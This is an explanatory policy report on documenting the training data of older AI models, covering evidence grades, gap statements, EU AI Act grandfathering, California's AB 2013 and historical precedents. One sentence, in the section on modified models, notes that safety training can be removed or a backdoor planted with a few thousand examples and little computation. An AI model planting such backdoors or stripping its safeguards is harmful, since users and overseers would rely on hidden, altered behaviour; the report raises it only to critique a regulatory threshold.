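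The three sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, and tracing reduced that to 30%. On Hugging Face, the label matched the traced licence only 35% of the time, though about three-quarters of the mismatches were missing labels. The more dangerous mistakes were among the 432 datasets whose creators had allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face showed 122 of them as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217.

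Mahari and colleagues report that licence labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These rates include restricted datasets with no label, so they overstate how often a site displayed a wrong licence. The researchers think contributors often mistook the licence for a project's code for the licence for its data, a mistake that anyone reconstructing a record could easily make.

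Even a correctly recorded licence may omit restrictions on a dataset's sources. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and traced each to its original sources. Only 21% of the text, measured in tokens, had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of its sources. Often this was because models from OpenAI or others had generated the text under terms that forbid using it to build competitors. Whether such terms bind someone who only downloads the dataset is disputed. A datasheet should therefore list the dataset's licence and the terms of its sources separately.

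Those terms also change. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the initiative used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track changes in websites' terms of service and robots.txt files. The same method could help establish what a website allowed on the day a developer's crawler visited.

### Rebuilding a record

Suppose the company behind Plover, the invented text model from 2021, now wants to document its training data. Before anyone drafts an answer, it should list everything that survives, which might include backups, code, crawl logs, contracts, old messages and copies held by partners. For each item, the company should note the date, the holder and a file fingerprint, which lets later readers check whether the file has been changed. It should also list what it looked for and didn't find.

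Interviews come next, because people can explain what the files are. When Fabris and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 226 datasets used in fairness research, they contacted the creators and other knowledgeable people, 79 of whom gave feedback. Plover's company should interview former staff as well as current ones, and speak to them separately so that one person's memory doesn't shape another's. "Did this script make the final dataset?" is a better opening question than "How did you filter the data?"

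The company can then rerun the surviving code on the surviving raw data. If the filter produces the same documents as the training set, the company has probably found the right version of the script. If a tenth of them differ, the company may have an earlier draft, or the code may have made random choices, as GPT-3's quality filter did. The company could also turn off one filter at a time, as Dodge and colleagues did with the blocklist, to see what each one removed.

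Some steps can't be rerun. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023), a template for data from online platforms, asks whether someone could readily repeat the collection today, and what the creators excluded and why. Both questions are worth adding to a late datasheet, since a website that Plover's crawler visited in 2021 may now block crawlers or no longer exist.

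Next, the company should recompute every statistic it can, including the number of documents, the languages, the duplicates and the share from each source. It should compare the results with any figures it published at the time and release the scripts. An exact match, like the one for BookCorpus, is strong evidence that it has the right files.

Every answer then needs a grade for the evidence behind it. "Likely" is too vague, since it can cover anything from a trace in the text to a guess. A simple scale could look like this:

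| Grade | Evidence | Example for Plover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Someone else can recompute the answer from surviving files | The number of duplicate documents |
| B | A log or document from the time supports the answer, but nobody can repeat the step | The date of the web crawl |
| C | Someone who did the work remembers it | An engineer recalls removing forum pages |
| D | The writer infers it from indirect signs | Missing front matter suggests that someone cleaned the books |
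| None | No usable evidence | The reason for the 50-word minimum |

One question may need several grades. For example, if the crawl log survives but covers only half the pages, the date of the other half might come from an engineer's memory.

Where there's no usable evidence, the company should write a *gap statement*, which says what information is missing and why. The statement should specify whether the company lost the record or never made one, and where it searched. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) proposes a similar register for drug discovery, to explain why researchers never produced certain data or why the results are unavailable. Authorised reviewers could check the register's confidential entries, which would stay unpublished. AI developers could use the same arrangement for records they have but want to keep private.

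### Hindsight

The main objection to a reconstructed record is that its writers know how things turned out. An engineer who dropped forum pages to save disk space may sincerely remember doing it to protect people's privacy. The company may also prefer the privacy explanation, especially if someone is suing it. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose its maker to legal risk, and they don't intend it as proof of what a dataset contains. Reasons given years later are weak evidence. In 2024, for example, OpenAI explained why it had deleted its book datasets, and in 2025 it withdrew that explanation.

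Evidence grades deal with this by separating what happened from why. If Plover's filter code survives, "the filter removed forum pages" gets an A. "We did this to protect privacy" gets at most a C, or a B if the company can produce a message from 2021 that gives the same reason. It can't get an A because people can rationalise at the time too. An auditor checking whose writing is missing can rely on the first statement and ignore the second.

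Grades are less useful against a company that wants to mislead. It could leave an embarrassing log off its list of surviving files, or give itself an A it hasn't earned. An outside reviewer can catch inflated grades by recomputing a random sample of the A answers and asking to see the documents behind some of the Bs. Omissions are harder to catch, but interviews with former staff may reveal files that aren't on the list.

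## Cut-off dates: which older models the law exempts, delays or covers

Whether the law excuses a developer that can't answer every question about its training data depends largely on when it released the model. *Grandfathering* means exempting things that already exist when a rule starts, or giving them more time or lighter duties. Lawmakers can do this in four ways.

- **Full exemption:** the rule never applies to an older model, whatever happens to it later.
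- **Exemption until modified:** the rule starts to apply once someone changes the model enough.
- **Delay:** the older model gets a later deadline.
- **Lighter duty:** the rule applies but asks for less, for instance by letting the developer declare that some information is missing.

The EU gives developers of older general-purpose models more time to comply and sets lighter requirements for those models. It exempts most older high-risk systems until someone modifies them. California's law covers systems going back to 2022 and applies the same requirements to older and newer ones.

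### Article 111 of the AI Act

The EU's rules are in Article 111 of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote one paragraph of that article and added another. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

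| Older model or system | On the EU market before | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
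| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of the EU's large border, visa and criminal-record databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Mark output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |

The Act's bans on certain practices, such as generating child sexual abuse material, apply to old and new systems alike.

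The Act regulates models and systems separately. A system is the product people use, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and a model is a component of it. A model from 2023 can therefore fall under the first row of the table while a hiring tool built on it falls under the second.

Whether a model qualifies for the delay depends on when the provider first made it available in the EU, not when the provider trained it. A model that a company finished in 2024 but first offered in the EU in September 2025 doesn't qualify, even if its records are as poor as those of a model released a few months earlier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers in this position to tell the AI Office how and when they will comply.

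### Gap statements for general-purpose models

Article 111 requires providers of older general-purpose models to "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. The article makes no exception for lost information, but the Commission's guidelines do.

One is that a provider can't undo past training. Suppose its crawler ignored a publisher's request in 2022 not to use its articles. To remove their influence, the provider would have to retrain the model without them or try *unlearning*, which means adjusting the finished model to behave as if it had never seen them. The guidelines don't require the provider to do either for past actions where this is impossible.

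The other problem is missing information, which the guidelines address in badly worded terms. They list information that is unavailable, or disproportionately burdensome to retrieve, as a further reason not to retrain. They also require the provider to disclose and justify "such instances" in its copyright policy and its public summary of training content. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) takes the sensible view that providers must explain missing information but needn't retrain where retraining isn't feasible.

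In its answers to common questions about the summary, the European Commission says that a provider may be unable to supply some information "despite best efforts", because it is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. The provider should then state and justify the gap in the published summary. Doing so serves a legal purpose as well as being good record-keeping.

Records can qualify as unavailable if a developer lost them or never made them, but not if it would just rather keep them private. To protect trade secrets, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires little detail about licensed data and doesn't require the exact mix of sources.

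The guidelines don't define a disproportionate burden. The cost of the search, the provider's resources and the usefulness of the information all seem relevant. Recreating C4 cost thousands of dollars, which a large company could hardly call disproportionate, although a small nonprofit might.

The guidelines also do not distinguish between information a provider lost by accident and information it deleted on purpose. Because providers must justify each gap, the AI Office has a reason to ask which happened. It should also be slow to accept a provider's first claim that data is gone, since OpenAI recovered versions of its deleted book datasets once it was in court.

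Gap statements have a weak legal basis because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In practice, the Commission's view matters most for now, because the Commission enforces these rules and says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The provision on gaps also mentions only the copyright policy and the public summary, not the confidential technical documentation, where providers must record curation details and the sizes of the training, validation and test sets. Annex XI makes some allowance for a model's size and risk, but needing fewer records because a model is small is different from having lost them. A cautious provider would include the same gap statement in the public summary and the technical documentation.

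Providers of free and open-source models can't avoid the issue, because their exemption from the technical documentation doesn't extend to the public summary.

A provider could be fined heavily for a false gap statement. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models or for intentionally or negligently giving misleading information in response to a formal request. The AI Office could therefore ask for evidence that a record is really missing, such as a list of the backups that the provider searched.

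### High-risk systems and the loophole objection

The rules for high-risk systems set quality standards for training, validation and testing data and require technical documentation. Under Article 111(2), operators of older systems have to meet these rules only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from the cut-off date onwards.

The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed both the high-risk rules and the cut-off because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. This gave companies 16 more months to release systems for sensitive uses under the exemption, and 24 more months for systems in regulated products.

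The exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider that has lawfully placed one unit on the market before the cut-off can keep selling others of the same type and model without new duties or certification. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could sell an identical copy in 2035 without documenting the training data. This "grace period" (the preamble's term) has no end date for private users.

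Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has called the exemption a loophole. The objection is strongest when a company knows the cut-off well in advance and can release a product early to avoid the rules.

The main reply to criticism of the exemption is that it lasts only until a system's design changes significantly. According to the preamble, any such change after the cut-off triggers full compliance, including the formal assessment required of new systems. Systems intended for public authorities also have a final deadline in 2030, which covers some of the most sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets benefits.

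This reply is fairly convincing for products that vendors retrain often, but weak for a hiring tool that a private employer can use unchanged for a decade. Lagodinsky's description seems fair in that case. The rule also gives vendors a reason to leave a flawed system alone, since retraining it to correct a bias could end the exemption.

A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

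This definition is hard to apply to older systems. Many never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no list of planned changes to compare with, and a change can't affect the compliance of a system that never met the requirements. A change of purpose is easier to identify. Selling a tool for ranking job applicants as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss would very probably count, while redesigning its menus would not. Whether retraining the same tool on newer applications would count is less clear.

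Using an old model doesn't exempt a new system. If a company builds a hiring tool in 2028 on a model from 2023, the tool has to meet the high-risk rules. The amended Act requires the model's supplier and the company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. If a record no longer exists, the company may have to choose another model or rely on its own tests.

### When a changed model counts as new

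For general-purpose models, the effect of a change depends on who makes it. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning or compressing it, is part of the same lifecycle.

An older model therefore keeps its 2027 deadline when its own provider updates it, however large the update. Once the summary is due, the provider has to keep it current. If further training makes it necessary to update the summary, the provider has six months to do so, or less if the new data makes a materially significant difference.

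When another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model:

*modification computation ÷ original computation > 1/3*

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A company that continues training all of a model's parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens, the threshold would be about 100 billion tokens, or 1.05 × 10²³ operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach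 the threshold.

Missing records can lower the threshold. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

Suppose an ordinary model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A modifier that knows this figure has a threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Without the figure, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 90 times lower. The total computation is therefore worth recovering even when the training data is gone. An estimate is enough, because the guidelines accept an error margin of 30%.

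The test is easy to apply but a poor measure of what a modification does. A developer can remove a model's safety training or plant a backdoor with a few thousand examples and a tiny fraction of the original computation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the underlying standard calls for a case-by-case assessment, so the AI Office could still treat a small modification as significant. The European Commission's summary of the guidelines makes this sound unlikely, since it calls the threshold high and says that most fine-tuning won't reach it.

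Lawyers differ on whether a model that passes the test is legally new. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* treats it as a new release, so the modifier has to comply immediately rather than by the 2027 deadline. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the guidelines seem to avoid calling it a new model, but concludes that the rules still apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025.

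Even then, the modifier's technical documentation has to cover only its changes, and its public summary has to cover only the data it added and name the original model. This is fair to a company that never had access to the original data. But a model can then pass through several companies that each fully document their own work, while the original training data remains undocumented. If the original developer has closed, there may be nobody left with a duty to try to document it.

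### California's AB 2013

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems and services released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, whether free or paid. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and developers had until 1 January 2026 to post documentation on their websites. They must also post documentation before each later release or substantial modification.

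The law therefore covers GPT-4, released in 2023, but not the original GPT-3, released in 2020. It also covers substantially modified versions of older systems that developers released after the start of 2022.

The documentation is a high-level, twelve-item summary of the datasets. The right-hand column below shows how a developer might answer each item if the training data is gone.

| Item | Where an answer might come from |
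| --- | --- |
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Contracts, papers and former staff |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Design documents and former staff |
| Number of data points, which may be a general range | Published totals or training logs |
| Types of data points | Papers, code and former staff |
| Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent | The list of sources; for a large web crawl, almost certainly yes |
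| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Contracts and invoices |
| Whether they include personal information | The list of sources, checked against California's legal definition, which leaves out much public information |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Contracts and the list of sources |
| Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | Surviving code; people or old messages for the reasons |
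| When the data was collected | Crawl logs |
| When the developer first used the datasets | Training logs |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Code and former staff |

Half of these items are yes-or-no questions, so a developer can often answer them without a copy of the data. The dates are harder to provide because people may remember the year of a crawl but rarely the month, and a web page's own date doesn't show when the crawler visited.

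AB 2013 has no provision for developers that can't answer because the information is lost. It allows only ranges for the number of data points and estimates for datasets that are still changing. An honest developer would write "unknown" and give the reason, as it would in the EU, but it has no assurance that this is enough. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so the risk is hard to judge.

The EU gives developers of older models two more years to comply and lets them admit gaps, whereas California required its disclosures sooner. But the EU asks for more detail than California does, including a list of the domains that supplied the most scraped content.

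### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that it was too vague.

The trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Retroactivity makes the claim stronger because a company that collected data when no law required disclosure could reasonably expect to keep the details secret. California required disclosure after the company had already spent the money.

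The leading precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 US Supreme Court case about data that a pesticide maker submitted to the government. The court held that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosing them could be a taking if the company submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted after Congress had changed the law, because by then the company knew the terms.

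By the same reasoning, xAI's argument is stronger for the first version of Grok than for Grok 3. xAI released the first version in November 2023, before AB 2013 existed. It released Grok 3 in February 2025, almost five months after Newsom signed the law. xAI may have collected some of Grok 3's data before the signing, but it had notice of the duty before it released the model.

Two other points count against xAI. The Monsanto case involved an explicit promise of confidentiality, but California made AI developers no such promise. The Supreme Court also declined to block disclosure of Monsanto's data because the company could seek compensation afterwards.

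A federal judge in California denied xAI a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which left the law in force while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described its supposed trade secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. Requiring specifics is sensible when a law asks for a high-level summary, since a company can disclose that it filtered a web crawl without disclosing how. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

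### One model under both laws

Suppose a company released a general-purpose model called Heron in the EU and California in March 2023. Heron has 50 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 1 trillion tokens. This took about 3 × 10²³ operations, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The developer still has the training text but has lost the crawl logs.

In June 2026 someone trains Heron further and releases the result. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the change is material, that Heron doesn't pose systemic risk and that the AI Office follows the one-third test.

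| Who trains Heron further | EU rules for general-purpose models | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its developer, on 2 billion tokens (0.2% of the original computation) | Heron is still the same model, and its developer has until 2 August 2027 | The developer must post documentation before release |
| Another company, on 2 billion tokens | The other company has no duties as a model provider; Heron's developer has until 2 August 2027 | The other company must post documentation before release |
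| Another company, on 400 billion tokens (40%) | The other company must document its 400 billion tokens immediately; Heron's developer has until 2 August 2027 | The other company must post documentation before release |

California's law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, expressly including fine-tuning. The definition has no computation threshold, so a small fine-tune can create a duty in California but not in the EU. The law is less clear about how far back the other company's documentation must go. The phrase "used by the developer" suggests that it must cover only the added tokens, but the law also requires a summary of the datasets used in the system's development, which could include the original trillion tokens.

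The lost crawl logs cause more trouble in California than in the EU. In the EU, Heron's developer has until August 2027 to search its backups, ask former staff and publish a statement explaining why it can't give the exact collection dates. California required the developer to disclose the collection period by 1 January 2026. For California, the developer could give a range based on what its engineers remember and label it as an estimate.

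Suppose a European firm has sold a hiring tool built on Heron since 2024 and switches to the fine-tuned version in June 2026. The switch doesn't end the tool's exemption from the high-risk rules, however much it alters the tool, because only changes made on or after 2 December 2027 count. If the firm instead switches in January 2028 and the change is significant, it will have to document the tool's training data, including whatever it can still learn about Heron's.

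## The argument for exempting older models, and how other industries handled it

Heron's developer would have none of this work if the EU and California had simply exempted every older model. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Developers had no notice that they would have to keep these records.
2. They can't supply the missing information at a reasonable cost.
3. Older models soon go out of use, so documenting them does little good.
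4. Exempting them does little harm.

For decades, the United States has exempted old factories and cars from newer pollution rules for similar reasons. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reports that supporters of such exemptions thought it cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one, and unfair to change the rules halfway through. Stavins also gives a political reason, which is that owners of existing plants can lobby, while future owners of unbuilt ones mostly can't.

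The notice premise is about fairness to developers, and the other three are about costs and benefits. An exemption could therefore still make sense for a developer that had plenty of notice, if documenting its old models were expensive and pointless.

### Notice

A company that trained a model in 2020 decided what to store and what to keep secret under the law at the time. *When Courts Become the Regulator* (Loring, 2026) raises the same point about AB 2013 and xAI's challenge to it.

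Developers did have some warning, though, and it became more specific over time.

| Date | Event | What developers could learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2018 | Gebru and colleagues circulate the first version of "Datasheets for Datasets" | Some researchers want written answers about how a dataset was made |
| May 2018 | The General Data Protection Regulation starts to apply | Organisations must be able to demonstrate that they handle personal data lawfully |
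| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | High-risk systems will need documents on the origin, selection and cleaning of their training data |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament proposes duties for "foundation models" | General-purpose models will probably need documentation too |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act | Annex XI lists the items |

The datasheet proposal created no duty to keep such records, but it makes it hard to argue that nobody had thought of keeping them. The data-protection regulation did create a duty, known as the accountability principle, but only for personal data. A developer could satisfy it with a file on purposes, legal grounds and storage periods that left out filter thresholds and mixing weights. The 2021 proposal came much closer to requiring these records, and its annex on technical documentation even used the word "datasheets".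 But the proposal applied to high-risk systems, and a company building a general text model could reasonably have thought that the annex did not cover its model.

The premise that developers had no notice of the rules is therefore mostly true of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and only partly true of GPT-4, released in March 2023. It is false of a model released in spring 2025, when the final Act had been public for most of a year. Article 111 gives all three models the same deadline. A cut-off based on notice alone would have fallen in July 2024 or earlier.

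A defender of the later date could reply that developers didn't know exactly what they would have to disclose until July 2025, when the Commission published its template for the public summary. This is a fair point about an item like the list of most-scraped domains, but a poor excuse for having no idea where the data came from.

Notice also matters more for some duties than for others. Fining a developer in 2027 for failing to save a crawl log in 2021 would be objectionably retroactive, but requiring it to disclose in 2027 what it still knows would regulate its conduct in 2027. Lack of notice is therefore a good reason to forgive lost records, but not to exempt a company from disclosing what is in the records it still has.

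### Cost

Some information is unavailable at any price, and a company that spends months looking for it could have spent them testing the model.

Other information takes little labor or money to document. Two outside researchers documented BookCorpus, and recreating C4 cost thousands of dollars. Loring notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their AB 2013 disclosures "without apparent difficulty". The California law requires only a high-level summary, so their experience is evidence about the easier items, not about rejected documents or the exact split.

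Because costs differ so much from one item to the next, the premise supports excusing particular items rather than exempting models because of their age. A model's release date is a bad guide to what its developer still has. OpenAI could search GPT-4's training data in 2023, and an exemption for older models would excuse OpenAI along with a laboratory that had lost everything.

Excusing lost items can also reward poor record-keeping. Suppose one company paid for years to store its crawled data and logs, while a competitor deleted everything to save money. The competitor can write a paragraph explaining that its files are gone, but the company that kept its records has to answer in full, and plaintiffs in a copyright case can demand its files.

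A rule made now can't undo a past deletion, which is the usual reply, but it can influence future ones. Companies are deciding today what to keep from current training runs, and they can see how regulators treat those that kept nothing. A full exemption would treat the careful and careless companies equally, but regulators would then not get the careful company's records either. It seems better to make reporting a gap more work than providing the records. A developer that says its records are lost could have to write a gap statement and also pay for tests that partly make up for the missing records, so that it saves little by having deleted them.

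### How long models stay in use

Many commercial models run only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can switch them off. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's equivalent page and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*. Each period starts on the date in the model's technical name, which may differ from the release date by days or weeks.

| Model | Date in name | Shutdown date | Months |
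| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |

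Anthropic had removed every Claude model dated before 2 August 2025 from the platforms it runs by 15 June 2026, more than a year before the EU's deadline for older models. The delay will probably act as a full exemption for these models, since a company has little reason to document a product it no longer offers.

A retired model may remain available or return later. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI may sell some customers continued access to a model after its shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' parameters and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. If it does, it will be offering models whose training data records nobody was required to complete.

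Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and keep using them. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who run such models, repeats the common observation that the models have no "undo button".

*Open AI in the Wild* treats the risks of releasing a model as irreversible. If a model is released without a training record, every copy lacks one too.

Google's BERT, whose first files on Hugging Face's *bert-base-uncased* page date from November 2018, is still downloaded tens of millions of times a month. The site's counter, which covers roughly the previous month, showed 66.9 million downloads in Hugging Face's April 2026 listing and 41.8 million on its *BERT community* page in June. Google trained BERT partly on BookCorpus, so the answers marked "Unknown" in the BookCorpus datasheet concern part of its training data. The site's most popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts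 sentences into numbers for search engines. It had 255.4 million downloads in a July 2026 snapshot described in Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

New models haven't displaced these old ones. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's mid-year report, lists no 2026 model among the 25 most downloaded and dates 13 of the 25 to 2022. Some of the 13 may be older. Hugging Face's records give two different models the same creation time in March 2022, down to the second, which suggests that the site added timestamps to a batch of existing models that day.

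Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that automated software inflates the counts for models from before 2023. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small Meta model as part of its routine tests. The researchers corrected for this by counting a download only if the model was less than a year old. This filter makes sense for comparing new models, but it can't show how long people keep using old ones because it excludes all downloads of models past their first year.

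Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked second among models created on the site between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4% of their downloads, even though it dates from 2022. It must have been a new upload of the old model. Scripts pointing to the original address are therefore a less likely explanation for these downloads, so the downloads are better evidence that people still wanted a model trained on LAION's links.

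The typical open model fades quickly. Hugging Face (2026) puts the average period of engagement at about six weeks, and roughly half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. But downloads are concentrated in relatively few models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* identified the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. These lists contained only 2,875 different models, which together accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The claim that older models soon go out of use therefore holds for most models, but not for some of the most widely downloaded ones.

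Those long-lived models are mostly small. Training BERT's base version took less than 10²⁰ operations, which is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, so the AI Act is relevant to it mainly when it is a component of a high-risk system. The premise is most accurate for large hosted models. Nobody can recall the copies of large open models, and download figures don't show how many are still in use.

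### Incumbents and early releases

Exempting older models leaves the Act's bans in force, and a buyer who wants a documented model can choose a newer one, so on this view an exemption does the public very little harm.

The first drawback of exempting older models is weaker competition. Stavins explains that established firms often support strict standards for new plants because the standards make it more expensive to enter the market, while the firms' own plants are exempt. This is less of a concern with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which replace their models every year or two and have to document each replacement, than with high-risk systems. For example, a newcomer that launches a hiring tool in 2028 will have to document its training data, while a competitor can go on selling an undocumented tool from 2027.

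An exemption can also encourage companies to release products early, though the evidence from the cut-off for general-purpose models is mildly reassuring. Claude Opus 4.1 is dated 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 is dated 7 August, so both seem to have missed the cut-off by less than a week. Either company could have hurried if it had valued the extra two years highly. But two releases are limited evidence, and Opus 4.1 may keep the later deadline anyway as an update of Opus 4. The incentive was also small, because the companies would have gained only a delay. Vendors of high-risk systems have a much stronger incentive to rush because they can gain an exemption with no end date.

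### Drugs approved before 1962

From 1938, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but they didn't generally have to show that it worked. Congress added that requirement in October 1962 and applied it to drugs already on sale. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, about 4,000 of the drugs approved under the old rule were still on the market.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs. Between 1966 and 1969, thirty panels of six experts examined the evidence that companies submitted for about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then had to act on the findings, and companies often challenged it in court. By 1984 it had finished 98% of the work and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective.

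FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that a company whose drug worked had to get its approval updated. A company whose drug lacked substantial evidence could ask for a hearing, and if it lost, it had to stop selling the drug. The decisions also covered an even larger number of copies that had entered the market without their own approval. Among the last few cases, the FDA issued decisions in 2022 on files from the 1970s, and a handful of cases remain open while the drugs stay on sale.

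This history weakens the premises about notice and harm. A company that launched a drug in 1950 had no notice that it would one day have to prove the drug worked, and Congress required the proof anyway. Years of ordinary use also hadn't exposed the third of drugs that didn't work, which is a reason to doubt that a lack of customer complaints shows an older AI model is sound. The treatment of copies also applies well to AI, since thousands of developers may build on one open model.

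The drug review is a better precedent for retesting older models than for making developers reconstruct their records. A company can run a new trial on an old drug because the pill still has the same effects. An AI developer can likewise run new tests of what an old model does, but no test will recover the list of pages its filter rejected. A review of AI models would also have to be much faster. Most of the hosted models in the table above lasted less than three years, about as long as the expert panels took to finish the first stage.

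### Medical software older than its standard

IEC 62304 is an international standard for developing and maintaining the software in medical devices. When the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2006, hospitals were already using a great deal of software that had not been developed to the standard. A June 2015 amendment added a route to compliance for this "legacy software". IEC's *Medical device software* explains in its introduction that the addition was meant to help manufacturers who had to show compliance under European law for designs older than the current standard.

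A manufacturer that takes this route doesn't have to pretend that it followed the standard all along. It works through four steps:

1. It reviews complaints and incidents from the software's time in use and assesses the remaining risks.
2. It compares the documents it has with those the standard requires. This is the gap analysis.
3. For each missing document, it considers how far writing one now would reduce risk, and it writes the ones worth having. Records of tests on the whole software system are the minimum.
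4. It records why continued use of that version is justified.

Innolitics' *IEC 62304 Audit Report* has a practical layout for the second and third steps, with columns for each clause's status, the justification for that status and how to fill the gap. Spyrosoft's *How to implement a legacy software gap analysis* adds that old software is especially troublesome when a manufacturer wants to change the device.

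Of the three precedents, this one is closest to the position of an AI developer with incomplete records. It ties the effort required to the risk, rather than granting a blanket exemption or ordering that everything be recreated. Heron's developer could apply the same approach to its lost crawl logs. An auditor needs the crawl dates to check whether a benchmark from late 2022 could have leaked into the training data, so the developer should spend time recovering them for that purpose. They aren't needed to measure whether Heron's output favours men over women.

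Heron differs from a medical device in two important ways. A medical-device company usually still has its source code, so an engineer can read it and write the missing design document, but Heron's parameters can't be read that way. A device also has a defined purpose, so its maker can say what might go wrong if a document is missing, whereas Heron is a general-purpose model and its developer can't foresee every use. The method suits a hiring tool built on Heron better than Heron itself, because the tool has a defined purpose.

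### Power plants built before the rules

Since the 1970s, American air-pollution law has set stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones. Lawmakers expected old plants to close and cleaner ones to replace them. Stavins uses a simple model to show why exempting old plants can delay their replacement.

A firm buys a machine if the profit over the machine's life at least covers its price *M*:

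*∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e⁻ʳᵗ dt ≥ M*

Here *NR* is the machine's yearly net revenue, *C(t)* is the cost of maintaining it at age *t*, *r* is the interest rate and *T* is the age at which the firm scraps it. Maintenance gets more expensive every year, and in a competitive market the firm keeps the machine until *C(T) = NR*. If a rule raises *M* for new machines only, firms buy fewer of them until *NR* has risen enough to make a purchase worthwhile again. The higher *NR* also makes it profitable to keep old machines longer.

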